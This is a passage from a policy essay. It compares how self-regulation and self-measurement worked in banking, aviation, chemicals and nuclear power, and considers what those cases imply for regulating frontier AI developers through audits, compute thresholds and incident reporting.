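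| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing | Rules already binding | Often Boeing's staff, on the FAA's behalf | Congress tightened oversight after the crashes |

Binding law was not enough in banking or aviation, because the regulated companies supplied the crucial measurements. Banks and Boeing faced strict rules but still had room to decide how those rules applied to them. This weakness differs from that of the legislative-threat model, in which a weak threat produces a weak agreement.

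King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with the American nuclear power industry, which set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. They cite the scholar Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute could turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". It twice gave its findings on a plant to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

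Nuclear companies were also few and competed little, so the threat of a shutdown may not explain the whole difference. King and Lenox tentatively concluded that self-regulation needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". The banking evidence fits this, since outsiders exposed the problem by comparing the banks' estimates with actual defaults. The 737 MAX case fits too, since the FAA had the power to act but hadn't been given the simulator test result.

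### How far the comparison holds for AI

Regulators in these industries could eventually compare claims with results. If a bank predicts that 1% of its 10,000 loans will default within a year and 2% do, supervisors see 200 defaults instead of 100. But suppose an AI developer estimates the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% when it is really 1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 99% at the developer's estimate and 90% at the true rate, so a decade without one would hardly help a regulator tell which figure was right.

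AI also changes faster. The 737 MAX descended from an aircraft that first flew in 1967, and inspectors could return to the same chemical plant year after year, but AI developers replace their models within months. A rule that takes 1,013 days to negotiate would be several model generations out of date by the time it was finished, unless it left the details to someone who could update them. And there are too few frontier developers to repeat King and Lenox's comparison of members with non-members.

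The finding about self-measurement probably applies to AI developers too. Banks understated their risk even though supervisors could check their estimates against actual defaults, and AI developers are less likely to be caught. Developers won't necessarily understate danger. In 2025, three of them applied biological safeguards without proof that their models needed them. But German banks underreported risk more when they had more to gain, so a developer's estimate deserves the most scrutiny when a valuable release depends on it.

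In the chemical industry, auditors' certification of management systems had no measurable effect on emissions or accidents. This is a warning for the White House accord, under which auditors check whether a company's controls work. It is also a warning for the Illinois law if its auditors mainly check whether a developer follows its own framework. AI audits could still achieve more, because the law already required chemical companies to do most of what was in their industry's code, which is not the case for AI developers.

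A floor like the one in banking is harder to copy because it relies on standard formulas that give a second estimate of the same risk. AI's nearest equivalent is training compute, which a developer can't reduce by choosing an easier test. A regulator could require certain safeguards above a given amount of compute, whatever the developer's evaluations showed. But nobody knows how to convert compute into expected harm, so the threshold would be much more arbitrary than banking's 72.5%.

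Congress tightened aviation oversight after two crashes. That sequence is a poor model for catastrophic risks from AI, because the first failure could be far worse than a plane crash. Regulators would have to learn from smaller incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, as aviation authorities also learn from near misses. To do this, they need developers to report incidents even when nobody has been hurt.
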